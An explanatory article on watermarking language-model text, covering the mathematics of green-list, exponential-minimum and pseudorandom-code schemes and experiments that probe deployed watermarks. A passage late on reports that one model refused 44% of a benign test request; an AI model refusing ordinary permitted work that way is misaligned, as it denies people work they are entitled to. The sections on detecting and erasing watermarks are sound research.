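# Undetectable and distortion-free watermarks for language models

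## What does it mean for a watermark to leave a model's text unchanged?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's writing. Readers cannot see it, but someone with the right key can test a text for it and conclude, with a known chance of error, that the model was the source. Schools would like to use such a test to catch plagiarism, and platforms to catch mass-produced propaganda. Without watermarks, they depend on software that guesses from style whether a model wrote a text, and *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) cites cases in which such software falsely accused students.

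In August 2026 Anthropic began to watermark the text of its Claude models, which Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), tied to the disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Google had already watermarked the output of its Gemini models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, traces both systems to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022, which OpenAI chose not to deploy. In one family of schemes, putting a pattern in the choice of words provably does not make the text worse, although readers of his post objected that it must. This is possible because of how a language model produces text.

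### Sampling, and the green list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a part of one. From the prompt and the tokens so far it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax formula turns the logits $l_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

The software around the model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until a special end token comes up. So the same prompt can give a different text each time. (The exception is a "temperature" setting of zero, where the likeliest token always wins.)

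*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early watermark, which changes the probabilities of the model's next token. Before each draw, the software hashes the previous token, scrambling it into a number, and uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model may only pick green tokens. A detector that knows the hash can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Someone who writes without knowing the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing $T$ tokens in a row without a red one is $1/2^T$.

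This "hard" rule damages predictable text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the rule may forbid it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a soft rule, which adds a constant $\delta$ to every green logit. With $\delta = 2$ and two equally likely candidates, one green and one red, the green token's probability rises from 50% to about 88%. If the red token starts at 99% and the green one at 1%, the red token's probability drops only to about 93%, so the model still usually writes "Obama" when it is red.

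This method detects marked text well. One sample text has 36 tokens, of which about 9 would be on the green list if the text were unmarked. It has 28, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. In a test on 200-token texts from a small open model, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts at a threshold that should flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked ones.

The rule changes the distribution of the text, here from 50–50 to 88–12, and a user who samples the same context often enough can measure the change. It also raises perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* that even a weak setting, $\delta = 1$, typically raises perplexity by 5–10%.

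### Aaronson's proposal and the trouble with repetition

Aaronson had already described a way around this in a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. It leaves the probabilities alone and changes where the randomness comes from. The ingredient is a pseudorandom function: a keyed function whose outputs look random to any efficient observer who lacks the key. The software feeds it the last few tokens and gets back one number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the smallest value of

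$$\frac{-\ln r_i}{p_i}$$

If the $r_i$ are uniformly random, $-\ln r_i$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, and dividing by $p_i$ gives one with rate $p_i$. Among several exponential variables, each is the smallest with probability proportional to its rate, so token $i$ is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$. But the chosen token tends to have an $r_i$ close to 1. Someone with the key can recompute the $r_i$ from the text alone, add up a score over all the tokens, and see that the total is suspiciously high. An OpenAI prototype needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

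Aaronson said in a talk that the user would notice no difference, provided the user cannot tell pseudorandom numbers from random ones. This is true only if each draw gets fresh numbers. When the same few tokens occur twice, the function returns the same numbers, so the second choice is no longer independent of the first.

How much this matters depends on the text, and lists are about the worst case. Kuditipudi and colleagues implemented a version that hashes only the last token and asked Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, for various lists. List items follow a comma or a line break, so the watermark used the same numbers to choose how each item began, and the lists became repetitive. Hashing more tokens helped a lot, though even a window of four sometimes gave noticeably repetitive text. A longer window also makes the watermark easier to break, since changing one token changes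 the numbers for every later token whose window contains it. According to Christ and colleagues, Aaronson's guarantee appears to hold only while no two outputs share a substring of a certain length.

### One bit at a time

Like Aaronson's scheme, the later schemes keep the model's probabilities but replace the random numbers used for sampling with numbers that the detector can recompute. This is easiest to see with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. The two-token case also covers larger vocabularies, because Christ and colleagues can write each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The token probabilities then determine the probability of each next bit.

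Let $p(1)$ be the model's probability that the next bit is 1, and let $u$ be a key number, uniformly random between 0 and 1. The watermarked model outputs 1 if $u \le p(1)$ and 0 otherwise. If $p(1) = 0.7$, the bit is 1 exactly 70% of the time, because that is how often $u$ is at most 0.7. To a user who does not know $u$, the bit therefore has the same distribution as one sampled without the watermark.

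The detector has $u$. A 1 tends to go with a small $u$ and a 0 with a large one, so the detector scores each bit $\ln(1/u)$ if it is 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ if it is 0. Suppose $p(1) = 0.7$ for three bits in a row and the key numbers are 0.12, 0.91 and 0.55.

| Key number $u$ | Output bit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.12 |
| 0.91 | 0 | ln(1/0.09) ≈ 2.41 |
| 0.55 | 1 | ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.60 |

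The total is about 5.1, while unrelated text scores 3 on average. Someone who happened to write 0, 1, 0 would have scored about 1.0 against the same key. The score does not use the model's probabilities. This matters because a teacher checking an essay does not have the prompt, and nobody can recompute the probabilities without it.

Both averages follow from short integrals. If the text has nothing to do with the key, $u$ is uniform whatever the bit is, and the expected score per bit is

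$$\int_0^1 \ln\frac{1}{u}\,du = 1$$

If the text is watermarked, the bit is 1 for $u$ up to $p = p(1)$ and 0 beyond it, so the expected score is

$$\int_0^p \ln\frac{1}{u}\,du + \int_p^1 \ln\frac{1}{1-u}\,du = 1 - p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) = 1 + \ln 2 \cdot H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the bit, the amount of random choice in it, measured in bits. At $p(1) = 0.7$, the entropy is about 0.88 and the expected score is about 1.61. At $p(1) = 0.99$, the entropy is 0.08 and the expected score is about 1.06, barely above the expected score for unrelated text.

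Three bits are too few to identify watermarked text, since unrelated text reaches a score of 5.1 about 11% of the time. A longer text makes detection easier because the expected surplus of watermarked text grows in proportion to its length $L$, while the standard deviation of an unrelated text's score is only $\sqrt{L}$. At $p(1) = 0.7$, a hundred bits give an expected surplus of 61 and a standard deviation of 10. For equally reliable detection at $p(1) = 0.99$, a text would need about 12,000 bits.

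### Predictable text cannot carry a mark

At $p(1) = 1$ the surplus is zero, and no other score would change that. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the marked model has to give it, and a person might give it too. Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, point out that flagging the answer risks a false accusation, while not flagging it risks missing a machine-written text. Aaronson makes the same point about the token after "2+2=", which has almost no entropy. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a general version for schemes that preserve the distribution. They show that as a model's text becomes predictable, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any detector add up to nearly one, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

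A guarantee of detection therefore needs a condition on the entropy of the particular text. Gao and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking (Part 2)*, notes from the next lecture of the same course, imagine a model with high entropy overall that nevertheless outputs one fixed string half the time. Any detector that flags that string as marked will also flag it when someone else writes it. Christ and colleagues address this with *empirical entropy*, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it produced. The fixed string has an empirical entropy of one bit. The output 1, 0, 1 in the example above has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147, so its empirical entropy is about 2.8 bits.

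### Five properties

A watermarking scheme consists of a procedure that draws a random key, a procedure that uses the key to generate marked text, and a detector. A security parameter, $\lambda$, sets how hard the scheme is to break. A quantity is "negligible" if it becomes smaller than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows.

*Soundness* limits false positives by requiring that, for any fixed text, the detector has only a negligible probability of flagging it when the key is chosen at random. Because the text is fixed before the key is drawn, this guarantee covers anything written independently of the key, whatever its style, which a style-based detector cannot offer.

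A watermark is *complete* if the detector misses unedited marked text with only negligible probability, provided the text's empirical entropy exceeds a stated threshold, which may depend on the text's length. It is *robust* if the same holds after the text is edited, and a robustness claim must specify which edits are allowed and how many.

The other two properties concern quality. A scheme is *distortion-free* if a single marked response, averaged over the random key, has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary response. The one-bit rule has this property if every bit gets its own independent key number. Slides from a UCSD course give "unbiased" as a synonym, and the MIT notes use "distribution freeness". Kuditipudi and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include approximate distortion-freeness across several responses.

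A scheme is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the original. In the definition of Christ and colleagues, the attacker gets access to the original model and to a second model that is either the original again or the marked version. The attacker may send both any prompts, choosing each based on earlier answers, and must still do at most negligibly better than guessing which one the second model is. If a scheme is undetectable, no efficient test of quality can find a difference either, because such a test would tell the two models apart.

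### Perfect once, obvious twice

Undetectability is a much stronger requirement than distortion-freeness. In the three-bit example, the first response is distortion-free because, averaged over the possible keys, its distribution is exactly the model's. But if the operator reuses the key numbers 0.12, 0.91 and 0.55 for every response, a user who repeats the prompt gets 1, 0, 1 every time. Two answers from the unmarked model would agree on all three bits only about 20% of the time. Over a hundred such bits, they would agree about twice in $10^{24}$ attempts, so a single repeated answer is enough for the user to detect the watermark.

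Varying the prompt does not hide the problem because, as Christ and colleagues point out in their slides, the first token of every response has the same bias. If the first key number is 0.12, every response begins with 1 unless the model gave 1 a probability below 12%. If a user sends a hundred different prompts for which the first bit should be 0 or 1 with equal probability, all hundred responses will begin with 1.

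Each response therefore needs fresh numbers, which the detector must be able to recompute from only the text and the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir derive them from the random opening of the response, while Kuditipudi and co-authors start each response at a random point in a long shared sequence of numbers.

### Why there has to be a secret

An undetectable watermark also needs a key that the user does not have. If anyone could run the detector, they could tell the marked model from the original by sending it prompts that call for long, varied answers and testing the answers. The detector would flag the marked model's answers, by completeness, but not the original's, by soundness. An operator may still publish the key, as Christ and colleagues remark. The watermark is then no longer undetectable, but the text stays as good as before for every purpose that does not involve the key.

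Even a secret key hides a watermark only from attackers with limited computing power. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited time could collect a moderate number of responses from the original model and the suspected watermarked one, then try every possible key until one flags the suspected model's text far more often than the original's. For a key of $K$ bits, this takes up to $2^K$ trials, which is possible in principle but infeasible in practice at $K = 256$. When the key is short, the marked and unmarked distributions therefore cannot be identical over many responses, and the claim that nobody can tell them apart has to rest on a cryptographic assumption.

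## How can a watermark stay hidden from someone who queries the model many times?

If every response needs fresh key numbers, the detector needs a way to determine which numbers a given response used. The operator could count the responses and feed the count into the pseudorandom function, but this would require maintaining a global counter, and the detector would have to try every value the counter had ever taken. The software could instead draw a long random label for each response. The detector would need that label too, but as Christ and colleagues point out, writing it into the text would reveal the watermark.

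"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" uses the text's own opening as the label. The opening of a varied response is already random, and anyone who has the whole text also has the opening.

### The algorithm

Generation works on bits, as in the two-token example, and has three steps.

1. The software samples bits from the model in the ordinary way, with real randomness. After each bit it adds that bit's empirical entropy, $-\log_2 p$, to a running total, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the bit that came out.
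2. When the total reaches $\lambda$, the software stores all the bits so far as the seed $r$.
3. From then on, it sets bit $i$ to 1 if $F(r, i) \le p_i(1)$ and to 0 otherwise. $F$ is a pseudorandom function with the operator's secret key, and its output is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\lambda$ has a toy value of 4 and the first four bits had probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Their empirical entropies are 1, 0.15, 1 and 2 bits, which add up to 4.15, so these four bits become the seed and the watermark starts at the fifth. If a prompt has only one sensible answer, the total never reaches $\lambda$ and the response is not watermarked.

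The software can keep the running total because it sees the model's probabilities. In steganography, the older practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking text, the encoder can usually only draw samples, so it cannot tell when the text has contained enough randomness. Most of those schemes therefore either assume plenty of entropy or lose their security without it.

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it cannot know where the seed ended. It therefore tries every possible opening. For each one it recomputes $F$ for the remaining $n$ bits, adds up the one-bit scores from the previous section, and flags the text if the total exceeds

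$$n + \lambda\sqrt{n}$$

This is $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average for unrelated text.

### Why the user cannot find it

The proof of undetectability begins by replacing $F$ with a truly random function. An attacker who noticed the replacement would have found a way to tell $F$ from random, which its security rules out. (Such functions exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography assumes this.)

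With a truly random function, a seed that has never occurred before gives numbers that nobody has used before, and the rest of the response is then an ordinary sample from the model. The marked model can differ from the original only when a seed repeats. But the software samples the seed with real randomness, and it stops only once the seed's probability has fallen to $2^{-\lambda}$ or less. After $t-1$ responses, the chance that the next seed matches an earlier one is therefore at most

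$$(t-1)\cdot 2^{-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 128$ and a trillion earlier responses, this is about 3 in $10^{27}$.

Clever prompts do not help the attacker. Asking for the same long preamble every time, to make the seeds match, also removes the preamble's entropy, so the seed extends until it contains 128 bits of entropy. In Aaronson's scheme, by contrast, a prompt can dictate the few tokens that determine the pseudorandom numbers.

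### False alarms and misses

Soundness limits false alarms on text written without the key. For each opening the detector tries in such a text, the scores of the remaining bits are independent exponential variables with mean 1. Christ and colleagues show that the sum of these scores exceeds the threshold with probability at most $(4/5)^\lambda$. A text of $L$ bits has $L$ openings, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $L \cdot (4/5)^\lambda$.

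Completeness takes more work. The earlier formula gives the average surplus of marked text, and a particular text could fall short of it. The proof therefore fixes the text and asks what its score can be. Suppose a bit came out as 1. Then the key number $u$ was at most $p$, so the score $\ln(1/u)$ is at least $\ln(1/p)$. Exponential variables have no memory: once one has passed some value, the excess has the same distribution as the original variable. The bit's score is therefore $\ln(1/p)$ plus a fresh exponential variable, and the same reasoning covers a 0. Over the whole marked part,

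$$\text{score} = \ln 2 \cdot H + E_1 + \dots + E_n$$

where $H$ is the empirical entropy of that part and the $E_j$ are fresh exponentials with mean 1. If $H$ is at least $(2/\ln 2)\,\lambda\sqrt{n}$, the first term is twice the margin in the threshold. The detector then misses the text only if the exponentials add up to $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ less than their average, which has probability at most $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. The unmarked opening can use up another $2\lambda$ bits of entropy. Allowing generously for that, the theorem guarantees detection once the whole text has an empirical entropy of

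$$\frac{4}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{L}$$

### How much text is that?

The paper reports no experiments, so the lengths here are calculated from its theorem. Take $\lambda = 128$ and the most favourable case, text with one full bit of entropy in every bit. A text of $L$ bits then has entropy $L$, and the guarantee applies once $\sqrt{L}$ reaches $4 \times 128/\ln 2 \approx 739$. That is about 546,000 bits, or some 32,000 tokens of 17 bits each, roughly the length of a novella. Such text would be gibberish, because full entropy makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely at every step. With a tenth of a bit of entropy per bit, or 1.7 bits per token, the required length grows a hundredfold, to 3.2 million tokens.

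These lengths reflect the proof more than the method. The parameter $\lambda$ sets both how much entropy the seed must contain and how many standard deviations above average the detection threshold lies. A normal choice for the entropy is 128 bits, but 128 standard deviations is an extremely high threshold. With $\lambda = 128$, the theorem's bound on the chance of a miss is $e^{-8192}$, or less than one in $10^{3557}$.

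An implementation could set the seed length and the detection threshold separately. For example, it could keep the 128-bit seed, lower the threshold to $n + 8\sqrt{n}$, and ignore openings that leave fewer than 400 bits to score. The false-alarm and miss rates would then each stay below one in ten million at the lengths in the last column, by the same kind of tail bounds that Christ and colleagues use. The proof of undetectability would still hold because it does not involve the threshold.

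| Entropy per bit of text | Length needed for the theorem, $\lambda = 128$ | Length needed with separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 tokens | about 32 tokens |
| 0.1 | 3.2 million tokens | about 2,500 tokens |

So the scheme may work for essays, though they must be long when the text is predictable. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) called the scheme not yet practical, mainly because others had found that it generated text slowly.

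### Finding the mark in an excerpt

The detector above needs the beginning of the response, but a student may well paste in only the middle. A second version by Christ and colleagues therefore renews the seed throughout the response. The software samples the first block normally and ends it when its empirical entropy reaches $(2/\ln 2)\,\lambda\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the block's length so far. That block is the seed for the next one, which carries the mark. Once this second block has enough entropy, it becomes the seed for the block after it.

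An excerpt is enough if it contains two complete neighbouring blocks, because the detector can use the first as the seed and score the second. This doubles the entropy requirement to $(8/\ln 2)\,\lambda\sqrt{L}$. Since the requirement grows with $\sqrt{L}$, doubling it quadruples the length needed, so the full-entropy text from the calculation above would need about 128,000 tokens. The detector must also try more combinations, because it isn't given the start and end of the seed block or the end of the marked one. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the text's length. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses this version as a building block for other schemes.

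### How little entropy could be enough?

No scheme can remove the entropy requirement entirely. Suppose an operator marks responses whose empirical entropy is at most $t$ bits. Each has a probability of at least $2^{-t}$, so there are at most $2^t$ of them. An attacker can repeat the prompt somewhat more than $2^t$ times and count how often each response appears. Responses that the detector flags must be more common in the marked model, because soundness means that the original model hardly ever produces them. This attack is feasible at $t = 20$, where there are at most about a million responses to count, but not at $t = 128$.

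High average entropy does not guarantee that a watermark can be detected either, as the earlier fixed-string example showed. In a starker example from Christ and colleagues, a model outputs nothing with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise writes a random string of $b/\varepsilon$ bits. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $b$ at 1,000, the model's entropy is above 1,000 bits, but 99% of its responses are empty, and no sound detector can flag an empty text.

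The other limit is that an attacker with unlimited computing time can search through all possible keys, and this search needs few responses. For a 256-bit key, the proof uses about 2,600 responses from each model if the detector flags nearly every marked response to some prompt.

These limits require an entropy that grows with $\lambda$ but not with the length of the text, so they leave room for improvement. A simpler scheme in the same paper needs only $6\lambda$ bits, or 768 at $\lambda = 128$, however long the response is. The software writes a complete response and, if its entropy is high enough, keeps writing new ones until $F$ maps one to $b$ zeros. The detector applies $F$ to a text and checks for the zeros. Unrelated text passes with probability $2^{-b}$, and the software needs about $2^b$ drafts per response, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires about a million drafts.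 Christ and colleagues left open whether one efficient scheme could combine the low entropy requirement with negligible false alarms.

Later constructions still require entropy in the text. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves undetectability from a different assumption, that a sparse secret parity rule is hard to learn from noisy examples. Its theorem requires at least 0.81 bits of entropy per bit of text. For 17-bit tokens, that is like choosing each token from about 14,000 equally likely ones, and no ordinary prose has that much entropy. The required length also grows faster than $\lambda^3$, while the 2023 theorem needs a length proportional to $\lambda^2$ for text with a constant entropy rate.

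*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) treats some entropy as necessary for an undetectable and robust mark, and examines where in the text that entropy must be. Its guarantee covers outputs with a long enough stretch in which a certain fraction of the tokens have high empirical entropy. The pseudorandom codes in the next section, which *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) introduced, use the same notion of empirical entropy.

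### Can outsiders notice the watermarks in use?

The schemes that companies and researchers have run are simpler, and a determined user can detect most of them by getting them to reuse key numbers. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* with a prompt that asks the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then name a populous country. If the watermark derives its numbers from the preceding tokens, the string fixes those numbers, so each string shifts the choice of country consistently across similar questions. On four small open models, their measure of consistency was 0.75 to 0.91 for Aaronson's scheme and at most 0.05 without a watermark.

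This prompt did not expose the scheme of Kuditipudi and co-authors, which starts each response at a random point in a shared sequence. But a sequence with 256 starting points can give only 256 different responses to one prompt. Under a formula from Gloaguen and colleagues, 1,000 requests for a story opening would return about 251 distinct texts with 256 starting points and about 791 with 2,048, compared with 1,000 from an unmarked model. Their test detected both versions on all seven open models they tried, for about 30 cents in query fees.

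They also tried the central idea of Christ and colleagues on Aaronson's scheme, applying the watermark only when the preceding tokens contained enough entropy. As they raised the entropy threshold, the outside test lost power faster than the operator's own detector did. This is some experimental support for the idea, though raising the threshold also weakened the watermark.

Going by its published description, Claude's watermark does not have this safeguard. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, in which the key and "a few words that come before" determine the next word. Anthropic says that readers cannot distinguish marked from unmarked text. There is also decent evidence that the watermark does not reduce quality. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source SynthID-Text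 on two open models, and a judge comparing answers to 500 prompts mostly called ties. But it is much harder to hide a watermark from a user who can make thousands of queries than from a reader with one answer.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a watermark by querying a model repeatedly, starting from a test by Gloaguen and colleagues that had detected SynthID-Text on a model they watermarked themselves. The test asks the model to copy a phrase ending in a run of digits and then add a random fruit from a list of four. If the digits consistently shift the choice of fruit, whatever the rest of the phrase, that suggests a watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, and found no sign of a watermark.

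Experiments on a small open model showed how copying text from the prompt can turn off a watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens before it have already occurred. If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, copying digits from the prompt turns off the watermark in the text being tested. It is unknown whether Claude's software counts them. Desyatirikov's redesigned prompt gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to remove the spaces, so that the model had to produce a new string.

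This time, the share of answers naming the fruit Fable named most often varied by 57 percentage points with the final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. The result was still "inconclusive" under the plan fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points under the same prompt, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

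Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had also listed the two comparison models as watermarked. With identical prompts and no refusals, Sonnet 5's swing rose from 12 to 47 points, and the digits favoured and disfavoured the same fruits as on Fable. Two newer watermarked models showed the same pattern. A quirk specific to Fable is unlikely to explain this, and Desyatirikov now considers a watermark the most likely cause. But Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift, although Anthropic lists it as watermarked too, and Desyatirikov can't explain why.

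## How much editing can such a watermark survive?

When a watermark computes each token's seed from the tokens before it, changing one token spoils that token's score and the score of every later token whose seed includes it. If the seed is the last four tokens, each change can spoil five scores, so changing a fifth of the tokens can erase the whole signal.

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is even more fragile. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the entropy of Alpaca-7B's replies at about one bit per token, so a 128-bit seed would span nearly 130 tokens. Changing any of those tokens destroys the watermark in all the text that depends on that seed.

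A capable enough user can remove any undetectable watermark by writing an unmarked answer without the model, as Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*. A scheme can therefore guarantee only that its watermark survives a stated kind and amount of editing.

### A fixed key and a flexible alignment

In the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the operator and the detector share a fixed sequence of $n$ random elements instead of deriving seeds from the text. For each response, the software picks a random starting point in the sequence and uses one element per token from there, returning to the beginning when it reaches the end. Changing a token therefore affects only that token's score.

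In the stronger of their two versions, each element holds one random number for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token by Aaronson's rule, usually called exponential minimum sampling. The other version, inverse transform sampling, stores one random number $u$ per element and a single secret ordering of the vocabulary. The software lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in that order, and picks the token whose interval contains $u$, so tokens late in the ordering tend to go with large values of $u$. This version needs two to three times as much text to give equally strong evidence.

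The detector isn't given the text's starting point in the key, so it tries every position. Insertions and deletions also misalign the text with the key, so the detector uses an edit distance, which lets it skip a token or a key element at a fixed penalty.

The two-token vocabulary shows why this helps. Suppose $p(1) = 0.7$ and the key numbers are 0.12, 0.91, 0.05 and 0.88. The output is 1, 0, 1, 0, which scores about 9.6 under the one-bit rule, where unrelated text averages 4. If someone inserts a 0 to make the text 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the first four bits score only 4.7 when compared with the key position by position. A detector that skips the inserted bit gives the text a score of about 9.6 minus the penalty for the skip.

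With so many alignments to choose from, some will fit well by luck. The detector therefore repeats the search with freshly drawn keys that have nothing to do with the text. If $R$ is the number of fresh keys, it reports

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of fresh keys that fit at least as well as the real one}}{R + 1}$$

If four of 999 fresh keys fit the text as well as the real key does, $p$ is 0.005. For text written independently of the key, the real key is like any other random key, so $p \le 0.01$ occurs at most 1% of the time, whatever the text looks like.

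### What the 2023 experiments found

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the scheme with $n = 256$ on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which continued news-like texts. With exponential minimum sampling and the edit distance, 35 tokens were enough for $p \le 0.01$ even after random substitutions, insertions or deletions affecting 40–50% of the tokens. This result is a median over 500 texts, so the detector caught at least half of them. Without the edit distance, the watermark withstood substitutions about as well but insertions and deletions much less well.

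The results were weaker for the instruction-following Alpaca-7B. Its replies to 200 instructions were at most 200 tokens long, with a median of about 100. Even without edits, only about 25% of the replies reached $p \le 0.01$.

Alpaca's replies are more predictable than text from OPT or LLaMA. Kuditipudi and colleagues measure this with the "watermark potential", which is one minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose. It is zero when every chosen token had a probability of one. The potential averaged 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B. In their bound on the $p$-value, the length needed for a given strength of evidence grows as one over the square of the potential, so Alpaca needs more than four times as much text as LLaMA. Replies usually gave $p$-values near zero once the potential, added up over all tokens, passed about 60. At 0.28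 per token, this takes about 214 tokens, which is more than the experiment allowed.

The green-list watermark with $\delta = 2$ did noticeably better on Alpaca, largely because it changes the distribution. Raising the green logits makes the text less predictable, which leaves more room for a watermark. A distortion-free scheme can use only the entropy the model provides.

### The price of a fixed key

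A short key also means that responses soon share parts of it, and the watermark is then no longer hidden from a user who compares them. Two responses of $m$ tokens overlap in the key with probability of about $2m/n$. Since $T$ responses form about $T^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of overlaps is about

$$\frac{mT^2}{n}$$

To keep this near zero, $n$ must be far larger than $mT^2$. For 1,000 responses of 500 tokens, $mT^2$ is already $5 \times 10^8$.

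A longer key hardly weakens the evidence. With exponential minimum sampling, going from 64 to 4,096 elements required only four to eight extra tokens. But the detector has to search the whole key, so its running time grows in proportion to the key length $n$. The edit-distance detector took 3.2 seconds on a laptop with a key of 10,000 elements. At that rate, a key of $5 \times 10^8$ elements would take about 45 hours for a single text. Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend a short key, such as 256 elements, though this makes answers less varied.

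*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* gets more variety from a key of the same length. After each token, the software jumps at random to one of the next $d$ key elements instead of taking the next one, so the number of possible paths through the key grows exponentially with the length of the text. The detector is also faster because its running time no longer grows with the square of the block length it compares. In tests on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, the scheme was more robust and efficient than the original. However, detection still takes longer with a longer key, and the paper proves undetectability only for a separate, theoretical construction.

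### A fresh codeword for every response

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn removed this trade-off in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so the receiver can still read it after some bits have flipped. The codewords of a *pseudorandom* code look like random bits to anyone without the decoding key. The software draws a fresh codeword for each response, so no two responses share their random numbers. All codewords have the same hidden structure, which the detector can test without knowing which codeword the software used, so its running time does not depend on how many responses the model has given.

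The software nudges each bit of the text towards the corresponding bit of the codeword. Suppose the model would normally output 1 with probability $p(1) = 0.7$. If the codeword bit is 1, the model now outputs 1. If it is 0, the model outputs 1 with probability 0.4. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall probability of a 1 is still $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$, and the output matches the codeword 80% of the time. The text is a noisy copy of the codeword, and later edits add more noise.

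Each codeword has the form

$$x = Gs \oplus e$$

Here $G$ is a matrix of zeros and ones with $n$ rows, $s$ is a fresh string of random bits, and $e$ is random noise that flips some of the bits. All sums are modulo 2, so $1 + 1 = 0$. The detector uses a second, secret matrix $P$, chosen so that $PG = 0$. Each row of $P$ selects a small number $t$ of the $n$ positions, for example the 3rd, the 80th and the 512th. Because $PG = 0$, the bits of $Gs$ at those positions always contain an even number of ones. Each row is a parity check, and the detector counts how many checks the text passes.

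A wrong bit upsets a check, and a second one in the same check repairs it. If a fraction $q$ of the bits is wrong at random, from the noise, the sampling and the edits combined, a check holds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2q)^t}{2}$$

For $q = 0.2$ and $t = 3$, this is 60.8%. A text would pass about 608 of 1,000 checks, while unrelated text would pass 500, give or take about 16. The checks have to be sparse because the surplus shrinks exponentially with $t$. (The operator also adds a fixed random string to every codeword. Otherwise a text of all zeros would pass every check.)

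### The assumptions, and what the codes tolerate

The proof that the codewords look random starts from the *learning parity with noise* assumption, which is that when $G$ is a random matrix, no efficient algorithm can tell $Gs \oplus e$ from random bits, even if it knows $G$. But the operator chooses $G$ to fit the secret checks, so an efficient algorithm might be able to tell it from a random matrix. The *planted XOR* assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random matrix from one with a hidden sparse relation among its rows.

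Christ and Gunn can also avoid the planted XOR assumption by making $G$ so narrow that it is almost exactly random despite the hidden checks. They then need a stronger form of the first assumption, in which even attackers with running time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ fail. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in the first version of the paper, and Christ and Gunn changed the parameters without losing any of their results.

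The resulting watermark survives cropping and random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, if enough entropy remains. Deletions are harder to survive because one missing bit shifts all the later ones. Christ and Gunn therefore replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits, most of which agree with it. Random deletions move the block boundaries a little, but the majority in each block still gives the right bit more often than not. This works at any deletion rate below 100%, but it makes the code very long. In the proof, each block is longer than the whole original codeword.

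The guarantee for deletions also requires the mismatches between text and codeword to behave like independent coin flips with a fixed bias. This roughly means that the entropy is spread through the text and that not too many tokens repeat. Christ and Gunn concede that this is unrealistic when each token becomes several bits, because errors in the bits of one token are correlated. They suggest using one bit per token instead.

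Random errors are also a mild test, because a user who has seen many marked responses might choose changes that do more damage. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, proved that a slight modification of the same codes withstands such changes. The detector still works if the user changes any fraction below one half of the codeword's bits, even if the user has the key for making codewords. If the code carries a message, the limit is a quarter, since a string halfway between two codewords could come from either. These results cover only substitutions.

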